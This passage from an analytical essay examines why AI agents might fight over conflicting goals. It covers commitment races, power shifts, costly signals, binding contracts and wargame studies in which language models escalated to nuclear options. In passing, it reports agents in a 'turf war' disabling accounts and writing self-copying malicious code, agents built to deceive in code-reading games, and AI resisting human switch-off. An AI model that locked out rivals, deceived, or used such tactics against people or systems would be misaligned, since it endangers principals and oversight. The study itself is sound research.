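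Clifton explains that this reasoning fails when proving strength also exposes something a rival can exploit. For example, an agent might be able to regain control of a machine through a hidden account, but if it proves this by revealing the account, its rival can delete the account.

His solution is to disclose the secret only after the other side has committed not to exploit it. The two agents then hold a lottery with the same odds as the fight, which both prefer to fighting because it destroys nothing. The agents could also leave the inspection to copies of themselves, which would report back only what the bargain required.

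Clifton cites his 2022 result with Anthony DiGiovanni that agents always have an efficient equilibrium available if they can make commitments and disclose private information conditionally. An equilibrium is efficient if no other outcome would be better for everybody. If agents that can make commitments still fight because of private information, either they could not disclose it conditionally or they failed to coordinate on an efficient equilibrium.

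### When one side is about to get stronger

Agents may also fight because one expects to be weaker later. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* analyses such power shifts between AI systems and humans. It does not discuss conflict between AI agents, but its argument applies to any two parties whose chances of winning will change.

Suppose agents A and B want the same program written in different languages, and having it in its preferred language is worth 1 an hour to each agent for the next ten hours. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning and suffers damage of 0.1, and the winner keeps control of the program for all ten hours. After the first hour, A's developer will upgrade A, which will then win a fight with probability 0.8.

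If B fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it waits, it can get at most 1 from the first hour. A could then expect 0.8 × 9 − 0.1 = 7.1 from fighting over the remaining nine hours, so it would concede at most 1.9. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.9 to B, so B attacks at once. Yet an equal share of all ten hours would have given each agent 5. A would be willing to promise that share now, but B knows that A will have a reason to demand more after the upgrade.

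If A could bind its upgraded self to equal shares, B would have no reason to attack. Goldstein calls an attack like B's preventive war, and Clifton calls much the same thing a preemptive attack. Goldstein adds that the side getting stronger may expect the attack and strike first. A binding promise by B not to attack would remove A's reason to strike first.

Small shifts are less dangerous. If the upgrade raised A's chance only to 0.55, B could get up to 4.15 in the last nine hours, and A could make up the difference by giving B most of the first hour, without a binding promise. Goldstein, drawing on Fearon, thinks sudden jumps in power are more dangerous than gradual growth. He expects such jumps from AI systems because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly and AI may speed up its own improvement. An agent that gets a new model or extra permissions can become stronger in a minute, which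 leaves its rival little time to look for an alternative to fighting.

Some settlements themselves shift power between the parties. Goldstein's examples are settlements over an AI system's right to improve itself and a human's right to switch it off. Whoever wins on either issue is stronger in every later dispute. Root access has the same effect among agents on a shared machine, because an agent that receives it as part of a deal can lock the other out and ignore the rest of the deal. A commitment could keep either agent from controlling root access alone, for example by giving it to a small program that both agents have read and that makes only the changes they agreed on.

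### The race to commit first

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing.

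Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AI agents could get caught in a race to do this. Suppose agents A and B disagree about a program's language, and each can hold firm or yield:

| | B is firm | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A is firm | −10 each | A gets 3, B gets 1 |
| A yields | A gets 1, B gets 3 | 2 each |

Let *q* be the probability, in A's view, that B will be firm. Being firm is then worth −10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) to A, and yielding is worth *q* + 2(1 − *q*). Being firm is better if

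3 − 13*q* > 2 − *q*,

which means that *q* is below 1/12, or about 8 per cent. If both agents think the other is almost certain to yield, both are firm and each loses 10.

More destructive fights make agents more cautious, but only if they judge each other correctly. If a collision did 100 units of damage instead of 10, being firm would be better only when *q* was below 1/102. Agents with accurate beliefs would then collide much less often, but two agents that wrongly expected each other to yield would still collide and do ten times as much damage.

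Now suppose the agents can bind themselves. If A binds itself to being firm and B finds out in time, B has to choose between −10 and 1, so it yields and A gets 3. But B can do the same to A, so each wants to bind itself first.

The ability to commit only moves the original problem to an earlier moment, when the agents know less about each other. Choosing whether to commit now or wait is the same game as before. If B waits, A gets 3 by committing now and 2 by waiting too, when they compromise. If B commits now, A gets −10 by committing too and 1 by waiting.

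Suppose each agent binds itself at a random moment within an hour, its commitment takes a minute to reach the other, and an agent yields if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. They collide about 3 per cent of the time and get an average of 1.6 each, less than the 2 each would get if both yielded. Each can improve its odds by committing a little earlier. If this leads both to bind themselves within the first two minutes, they collide 75 per cent of the time and lose an average of 7 each. Agents that calculated well would stop before this point, since yielding guarantees them at least 1, but the danger is that each expects the other to stop.

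Kokotajlo points out that the race depends on whether an agent commits itself before it learns what the other has committed to, rather than on which agent commits first in time. Once an agent knows that the other is bound, its best move is to give in. It may therefore prefer not to find out, even though a capable agent would normally want to learn as much as it could before making an irreversible decision.

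Commitments can lead to conflict even when neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying by slightly different standards of fairness, both of them respectable. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain.

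For example, suppose that if A gets a payoff of *a*, the most B can get is 1 − *a*², and both get 0 without a deal. The Nash solution gives A about 0.58 and B about 0.67, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 0.62. If A insists on the second standard and B on the first, A demands 0.62 and B demands 0.67, and no deal can satisfy both. Two agents that wanted only to be treated fairly would end up in conflict over a difference of about 0.05. If they swapped standards, their demands would be compatible and they might never learn that they disagreed.

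Some of Kokotajlo's critics expect intelligent agents to see the trap and avoid it. He replies that the pressure to commit early may lead agents to commit before they are wise enough to do it well. He also gives several reasons why threats and costly fights, which are fairly rare among people, might be more common among AI systems. A system that can edit its own code can commit itself more firmly than any person. Its victims may find it harder to retaliate, and it may care less about its reputation. He holds these views tentatively and says he is not certain the problem is big.

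### Can agents avoid the collision?

Some agents may avoid this conflict because they are alike. If an agent knows that the other is a copy and will make the same choice, it should yield, because it gets 2 if both yield and −10 if both bind themselves. But two copies that do not reason this way are especially likely to bind themselves at the same moment.

Agents could also attach conditions to their commitments. Clifton suggests a hierarchy in which agents whose commitments are incompatible try to resolve the clash through a second bargaining process, then a third if that fails. In the game above, an agent might bind itself to be firm unless the other has done the same, in which case they toss a coin to decide who yields. Two such agents get an average of 2 instead of −10.

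A fallback that usually works can be worse than none, though. Without a fallback, agents with accurate beliefs are each firm one time in 12. An agent would do better to be firm if others were firm less often than that, and to yield if they were firm more often. The agents therefore collide once in 144 encounters and get an average of about 1.92 each.

If the agents can fall back on a coin toss that fails one time in 20, perhaps because they cannot agree on how to run it, being firm against a firm opponent is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4. That is better than the 1 an agent gets by yielding. Against an opponent that yields, being firm is still worth 3 rather than 2. Both agents are therefore always firm, so they collide in one encounter in 20 and average only 1.4 each. The coin toss leaves them better off than before only if it fails less than once in 144 encounters.

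Clifton similarly warns that more credible commitments could embolden agents to threaten each other more often and so increase the total damage. Several levels of fallback would help if they failed independently, because three levels that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in 1,000 encounters. But agents that disagree about fairness at the first level will probably disagree about it at the next two.

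Another remedy is for a platform to impose a delay before any commitment takes effect, so that agents could see each other's commitments and withdraw those that clashed. Every agent would gain if all of them waited. But an agent that got around the delay would still get 3 by binding itself while the others could only react, so a custom of waiting would not be enough and someone would have to enforce the rule.

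An agent might instead adopt a policy of never yielding to anyone who committed first in order to exploit it. If others knew about the policy before they committed, they would gain nothing by racing to commit first. But the policy is itself a commitment, and an agent that adopts it after its rival has already committed will end up in conflict with that rival. Kokotajlo's two fair-minded AGIs had policies of this kind.

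### Why capable agents might still fail

Even agents that would gain from inspecting each other may be unable to do so when it matters. Clifton's first worry is that if becoming transparent is slow and difficult, an agent that tries it may fall behind rivals that spend the same effort on becoming stronger. He thinks this is most plausible while several AI systems are quickly approaching or passing human ability.

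Another worry is that AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can build successors, examine each other's workings or anticipate their own disputes. In the turf war experiment, which fits this pattern on a small scale, the agents could disable accounts and write self-copying malicious code but had no way to make a promise binding.

The agents had a crude way to bind themselves to fighting, because their automated attacks would continue even if they changed their minds. A credible promise of peace is harder to make, because an agent can show that one attack program is running but cannot easily show that it has no others and will not write one later. Agents may therefore learn to make credible threats before they can credibly promise peace.

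Clifton also worries that verification may have limits that even very capable agents can't overcome. The only way to find out how willing a complex system is to fight might be to run simulations that take a lot of computation, and the other side might still doubt that it had been given the real system to simulate. Today's agents already have a version of this problem, because the language model inside an agent consists of billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the model will do. Goldstein also notes that AI systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike the ones their developers tested, and a war or serious dispute is likely to be one.

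An agent could try to make a commitment credible by writing a short program that others can read and letting the program decide. But its principal might then replace the program or send new instructions, so others have little reason to rely on the agent's promise unless the principal is bound too. Developers also want to be able to correct their agents, which they can't do if nobody can release an agent from its commitments. Safe agents may therefore be less able to make credible promises than dangerous ones. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* says it may be impractical for agents to reveal their code or strategies at all.

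### Tests of language models that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models understand programs well enough to play open-source games. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate ten times in a row with a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified 88 per cent of the programs correctly after the researchers removed comments and revealing names. When they scrambled every name in the code, it still classified 84 per cent correctly.

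This is good for reading unfamiliar code, and newer models would probably do better. But an agent deciding whether to trust a rival needs to be right far more often. The fallback in the game above, for example, had to work 143 times in 144. The test programs also used a fairly simple opponent and weren't written to fool a reader, whereas a hostile agent's program might be. Models did worse on programs with randomness, such as the one that sometimes cooperates without looking.

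In a second experiment, agents based on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs that played against each other over ten rounds. Between rounds, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped.

Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote programs designed mainly to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers then simulated a population in which more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoffs displaced both. Readable code therefore allowed agents to cooperate, but deception could still succeed.

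The programs also read each other's code much less after the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents switched to simple rules based on the opponent's past moves. This suggests that readable code was less useful to them once they had a history together. Readable code might matter more between strangers, or before a single irreversible act.

### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared other ways to make cooperation worthwhile. Six models played four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. With nothing to support cooperation, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. The researchers then tried binding contracts, in which players agreed to pay each other depending on what they did, and mediators, to which players could hand over their moves. Players could see a mediator's plan, which might be, for example,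 to cooperate for everybody if all the players used the mediator and to defect if any did not.

Cooperation was scored from 0, where everybody defects, to 100, where everybody cooperates. Contracts scored about 80, mediators about 70, and repeated play with the same partner 59. Telling players how new partners had behaved before scored only 23 to 32. In theory, each of these methods can support full cooperation, but everybody could also keep defecting. The experiment therefore shows that even when a good equilibrium exists, a lot can depend on whether agents find it.

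Contracts did best, but they work through payments. Tewolde and colleagues note that payments may be impossible when somebody is attached to a particular object, and Ginges and colleagues found that offers of money can make disputes over sacred values worse. The results for mediators are probably a better guide to disputes over goals, because agents can let a mediator choose a program's language without putting a price on the choice. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate even when delegating would have helped them.

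Promises that nobody enforces are less reliable. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models crossed a board of coloured squares. Each player needed coloured chips to move and could promise to use its own chips for some of its partner's moves. On average, players failed to deliver on 32 per cent of these promises when they came due. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B. Some of these failures happened because the player had run out of chips, so they were not betrayals.

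The researchers then let the players negotiate contracts before the game. In one version, software made the agreed payments, and a player that could not pay scored zero. This version raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language and a separate model judged which moves it covered.

The wording mattered most on boards where neither player could finish without the other. Both players reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract in code, and only 46 per cent with one in ordinary language. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few. But players with an ordinary-language contract were more likely to think it covered everything they needed, so they turned down the extra trades that would have got them to the goal. A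 vague agreement can be worse than none, even when both sides mean to keep it.

Contracts mainly helped the weaker player. On boards where only one player could finish alone, contracts written in code raised the other player's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Weaker agents may therefore want binding agreements more than agents that expect to win without them.

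In both the *CoopEval* and the board-game experiments, a contract took effect only if everyone accepted it. No agent could bind itself alone to a demand and leave the other to accept or refuse, so neither experiment tested a commitment race. The board game did show that firm demands can be effective. In another version of the contracts, players could promise each other part of their final scores. Stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points, when reaching the goal was worth 20. They could risk refusal because they were able to finish alone. An agent without that advantage could try the same tactic by binding itself to its demand, and it would do well until it met another agent that had also bound itself.

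## Do threats and signals restrain AI agents in a crisis?

An agent that cannot bind itself can still threaten to fight, but the threat works only if the opponent believes it. The opponent can rarely see how much the agent cares about the issue or how much damage it would accept. Fearon regarded this uncertainty as one of the main reasons rational parties fight, because each side gains by exaggerating its resolve.

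### Why a plain threat is hard to believe

Suppose agent B's program is running on a shared server, and agent A is deciding whether to replace it with its own. B is either resolved, and values keeping its program at 3, or irresolute, and values keeping it at 1. If they fight, each is equally likely to win, and the fight costs each of them 1. B's payoffs are then:

| | Resolved B | Irresolute B |
|---|---|---|
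| A stays away | 3 | 1 |
| A moves in and B yields | 0 | 0 |
| A moves in and B fights | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A resolved B will fight and an irresolute B will yield. If A values having its own program in place at 1, it gains 1 when B yields and expects to lose 0.5 when B fights. A should move in unless it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be resolved. If A puts the chance at one half, it moves in, and half the time it starts a fight that leaves A with −0.5 and B with 0.5. If A had known that B was resolved, it would have stayed away, leaving A with 0 and B with 3.

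If B only tells A that it will fight, A learns nothing, because a B that would back down also gains if A believes this and so will say the same thing. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about states.

### Paying now, or paying for backing down

A costly signal is more informative than a plain threat because an agent without resolve would not find it worth sending. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by accepting a loss immediately, for example by mobilising troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty for backing down later, for example by making a public threat that voters will remember. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost.

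In the example, an irresolute B gains 1 if A stays away, so it will never give up more than 1 to send a signal. A resolved B gains 2.5, because it keeps 3 instead of getting 0.5 from a fight. If B visibly gives up something worth slightly more than 1, A can conclude that B is resolved. B is left with almost 2, much more than it would get from a fight.

B can lose less by tying its hands. Suppose B arranges to lose 0.6 if A moves in and B yields. Even an irresolute B would then rather fight, because it would lose only 0.5 by fighting. A expects a fight from either kind of B, so it stays away and B loses nothing.

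This fails if nothing can deter A, perhaps because it has an absolute instruction to install its program and gives no weight to the damage. An irresolute B would then have to fight when it would otherwise have yielded. Sawada and colleagues show that tying hands can make war more likely for this reason. A weak commitment can also cause fights. If B lost only 0.2 by yielding, an irresolute B could bluff and still back down, so A would sometimes test the threat and end up fighting a resolved B.

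It is unclear what software agents could sacrifice to make a threat or signal credible. An agent that uses up computing time may be spending its principal's money, which is weak evidence of its own resolve. Audience costs require others to recognise and remember the agent, and a new copy under a new name has no reputation to lose. Even for states, Sawada and colleagues find only limited evidence that audience costs are usually large enough to commit leaders to a fight.

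Many signals also change who would win. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens next but makes victory more likely. In his model, this makes bluffing possible. An agent that acquires extra accounts to show its determination likewise becomes more dangerous. Its rival may mistake the signal for the start of an attack, as in Jervis's spiral model.

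Signals of peaceful intent have a related problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers countries competing to build powerful AI, argues that when the winner might gain a decisive advantage, it will be hard to tell restrained actors from aggressive ones using signals that only convey information. An aggressive actor that expects to gain such an advantage can make large sacrifices to look harmless and still benefit overall.

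Sawada and colleagues propose a signal that requires less sacrifice. Before a defender knows how much it will care about an issue, it binds itself to a rule that assigns a visible action to each level of resolve. Because it cannot depart from the rule later, the actions only have to look different, so a tiny sacrifice is enough. The usual meaning of the signal can reverse, so that an irresolute defender makes the sacrifice and a resolved one does nothing. They suggest that governments could use automated systems to apply such a rule. AI agents could do something similar with a program that reads their instructions and reports how firm they are, but others would have to be able to verify it.

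### A simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed test of threats between language models. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

One state had better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other had a larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, a rising power challenging an established one, and a threat to a regime's survival. Nine games had only a general limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

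On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's move. It then chose a public signal, which declared what it intended to do, and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a value from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

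The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Payne uses territory to represent anything one side can gain only at the other's expense.

The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose any action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the model that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

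### How far the models escalated

Each model played 14 games, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows the share of those games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical use (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
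| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 comes from two games, and accidents caused the outcome in both. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other. Gemini's single case was deliberate.

The paper uses its widely quoted figure of 95 per cent for two different things. In the results section, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In a later section, it is the share of games in which tactical nuclear weapons were used. The table confirms the first claim, because 41 of the 42 players reached the signalling level, which means both sides did so in 20 of the 21 games.

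The table does not settle the second claim, because it is compatible with anything from 16 to 20 games reaching the tactical level. That level also includes two actions, at 850 and 950, that involve threatening and preparing to attack cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a state threatened strategic retaliation although no one had used a nuclear weapon, so counting everything above 450 as use probably overstates how often the models used one.

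Even so, the models used nuclear weapons often by any historical standard, and they never chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Their mildest action was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose about 7 per cent of the time. This was a withdrawal for a state that had advanced, so Payne's statement that no model ever withdrew is too strong. But no model gave up anything it had held at the start.

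### What the signals and threats achieved

The models did roughly what they had announced about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 matched its signals in 75 per cent of turns, Claude in 72 per cent and Gemini in 50 per cent. Payne used a loose definition of a match, counting any action within 50 points of the signal. A state that announced a diplomatic protest (3 points) and then sent troops across the border (50 points) would have counted as matching its signal.

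Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500 went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it.

The signals may also have come too late to prevent the moves they announced. According to one appendix, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, after both had acted. Another appendix describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, which is inconsistent with the first account. If the first account is right, a signal could build or damage the sender's reputation but could not warn the other side about the current move.

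Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they produced compliance. Of 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), 77 (27 per cent) were followed by a milder action from the opponent on the next turn. Opponents became milder after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

However, these figures do not show that threats made matters worse. The remaining 73 per cent of conditional threats include cases in which the opponent continued as before. If a state threatens to retaliate against a nuclear strike and no strike comes, the threat may have worked even though nothing changed. The figures also lack a comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, often without acting on them, so the result mostly reflects how other models responded to one model with a reputation for bluffing.

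The evidence that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict is weaker still. It comes from the three games in which a model played itself:

| Players | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Claude's game against itself fits the claim that credibility speeds up escalation, because the two players believed each other's threats and escalated quickly. But GPT-5.2 was just as credible to itself and never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, while the two Geminis distrusted each other and made nuclear moves immediately. The games also used different scenarios. They show that credibility does not guarantee restraint, but not that it generally speeds up escalation. What rivals believe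 a party will do probably matters more than how credible it is. GPT-5.2's rivals often believed that it would hold back, and took advantage of that.

The accidents may be the most relevant part for software. They happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, but none ever did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. A short message might have prevented some of these misreadings, but an aggressor could send the same message after a deliberate attack, so it would have had the same credibility problem as a threat.

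### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline:

| Model | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline | Wins against rivals without a deadline | Wins against rivals with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In the race for minerals, it was behind on the last turn and chose a nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Its rivals had learned to expect restraint and did not anticipate such attacks.

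A deadline can make escalation reasonable for a losing agent. Suppose winning is worth 1, and a drastic move has a 30 per cent chance of winning but does damage worth 0.2 to the agent that makes it. The move is worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. An agent with plenty of time should hold back if its chance of recovering by milder means is above 10 per cent. On the last turn that chance is zero, so the same agent should make the drastic move.

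The two sets of games differed in more than the deadline, as Payne acknowledges. The scenarios without deadlines concerned alliances and changing power. In one scenario with a deadline, the models were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another, defeat meant the end of the regime. GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to these stakes. The race for minerals is better evidence about deadlines because survival was not at stake, but GPT-5.2 played it only twice with a deadline. The other two models barely changed their average level of force.

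Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated the effect of a deadline better. Two agents repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Attacking an agent that did nothing was the best outcome, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and then being attacked while doing nothing. Every game lasted at most ten periods, but only one version told the agents so. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games of every version:

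| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Average number of peaceful periods before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Two agents, known length | 100% | 1.7 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents with public messages, unknown length | 42.5% | 0.03 |

When the agents knew how long the game would last, every game became a war. Their private reasoning followed the standard argument that an agent has no future peace to protect in the last period, so it should attack then. Each agent expects this of the other, so it should attack one period earlier, and so on back to the start. This explains why the agents usually attacked well before the end. In contrast, half of Payne's deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline.

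Some of the increase with three agents comes from having more agents, because one attacker is enough to end the peace and a third agent is another potential attacker.

AI agents often have time limits or computing budgets, so many of their disputes have a last turn. If an agent can install its program just before its session ends, its rivals have no time to respond. The deadline is much less dangerous if the outcome at that moment isn't final, for example because the rivals' principals can restart their agents the next morning.

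### What carries over to disputes about goals

Payne's scenarios were not only about resources. In the alliance scenario, the two states disputed territory, but according to their prompts, the real issue was leadership and ideological credibility. The scenarios about rising and declining powers were partly about rank. With the same stakes in the alliance scenario, how far the dispute escalated depended on which models were playing. Claude and Gemini threatened strategic nuclear strikes within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at nuclear signalling for all 40.

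The finding that the models did not concede applies less well to other settings. Their prompts included a warning that backing down would look weak and invite further challenges. Concessions also hurt a model's score, because the milder side lost territory on each turn. Under the published rules, the states' armed forces wore down, but players gained nothing for peace and lost nothing for civilian deaths. A player that wanted to win had almost no reason to concede, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do in a job where it cared about other things.

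The turf war experiment had few of these pressures, and many of its agents accepted a truce. They were different models, working for users who presumably wanted a functioning system, and they could explain their orders to each other. Payne's players could issue statements, but the rules gave their leaders no shared goal to reveal. His games are therefore a better guide to disputes in which only one side can win than to those in which the parties can trade.

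The models were also playing characters. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and Gemini repeated this description when it explained its erratic moves. An agent instructed to defend a principle no matter what would also have a role that rewards firmness. But models may behave differently in a simulated war, where nobody is harmed, than when they handle a real customer's data.

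Payne warns that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with confidence. The paper also contains some inconsistencies. For example, the rate at which opponents became milder after actions at the tactical level is 18 per cent in one passage and 14 per cent in another. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the exact rates matter less than how the signals failed.

### Nuclear choices without an opponent

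*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a much larger but simpler test. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models answered each prompt five times.

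In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear force in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

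Much of the apparent contradiction between these results and Payne's comes from what each study counted. Payne counted games in which a model ever reached a given level, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model that chose nuclear use in 1.9 per cent of independent decisions would do so at least once in 54 per cent of 40-turn games. Payne reports that 28 of 658 choices, about 4 per cent, were actions at the tactical level or above that were followed by another turn. Including such actions on final turns would raise the figure, but in both studies models threatened far more often than they struck.

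The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such a model might have no fixed resolve for an opponent to judge. Even an honest statement of its intentions may not predict what it will do if it faces the same decision again.

Frightening language affected the models' advice less than which country they were advising. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and suggesting a strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear options by 4.2 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 8.3, but made no significant difference for five of the eight models. Across all models, the rate of nuclear options was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference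 may reflect the countries' real policies. GPT-5.2's small response to the frightening language suggests that such language alone does not explain its change in behaviour in Payne's deadline games.

This benchmark cannot show a dispute escalating, because no other party responds to the model's choice. It also has no option to concede anything, and Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts for comparison. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Across all the topics, the alternatives that models proposed often combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. A fixed list of moves may therefore make models look more committed to force than they would be if they could negotiate.

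### Other wargames

Earlier studies also found that models escalated. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, and all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

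Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the Rivera study with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tested simple ways to reduce escalation. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered the average escalation score by only 8 per cent. Asking the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before each move lowered it by 57 per cent, and making the model's output less random lowered it by up to 48 per cent. Escalation still increased during the game, but more slowly.

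The difference in results between the two prompts suggests, as Anthropic's tests did, that models need a reminder to use information they already have. Elbaum and Panter tested only one weak model, with ten runs for each change, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found that models' tolerance for harm grew during a crisis. In 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, a measure of the civilian casualties the models would accept rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Tests with only a single decision would not detect this increase.

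The language of the prompt can also affect how readily a model escalates. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, the same study found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Restraint that changes with the language is a poor guide to how an agent will behave in an unfamiliar dispute.

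Chupilkin's games suggest that non-binding messages can help prevent attacks. Letting agents send each other public messages reduced the share of games that ended in an attack from 65 to 42.5 per cent. This is consistent with the theory of costly signals, because two agents that both prefer lasting peace to mutual attack can use talk to coordinate on peace.

But the timing suggests that the messages had little effect. Agents could not read each other's messages until the second period, and almost every war began in the first. Chupilkin's averages imply that about 33 of the 80 games with messages ended in an attack in the first period, compared with about 51 of the 80 without messages. In both versions, games with no attack in the first period nearly always stayed peaceful. The agents therefore seem to have held back because they expected to be able to talk, or because the prompt mentioned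 communication, not because of anything the other agent said.

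## What brings a dispute to an end short of disaster?

A dispute over goals can stop doing damage long before anyone settles it. Two agents may still disagree about which language a program should be written in, but their dispute stays limited if one doesn't retaliate when attacked, if both wait for a decision, or if neither can do much harm. These remedies have drawbacks, and some make agents more willing to fight.

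### Letting an attack pass

A simple way to deal with a rival is to copy its last move, which game theorists call tit for tat. It rewards cooperation and punishes every attack. But when two agents both use it, one mistake can start a feud that neither intended. Suppose agents A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. In round 2, A defects by accident:

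| Round | A, never forgiving | B, never forgiving | A, sometimes forgiving | B, sometimes forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
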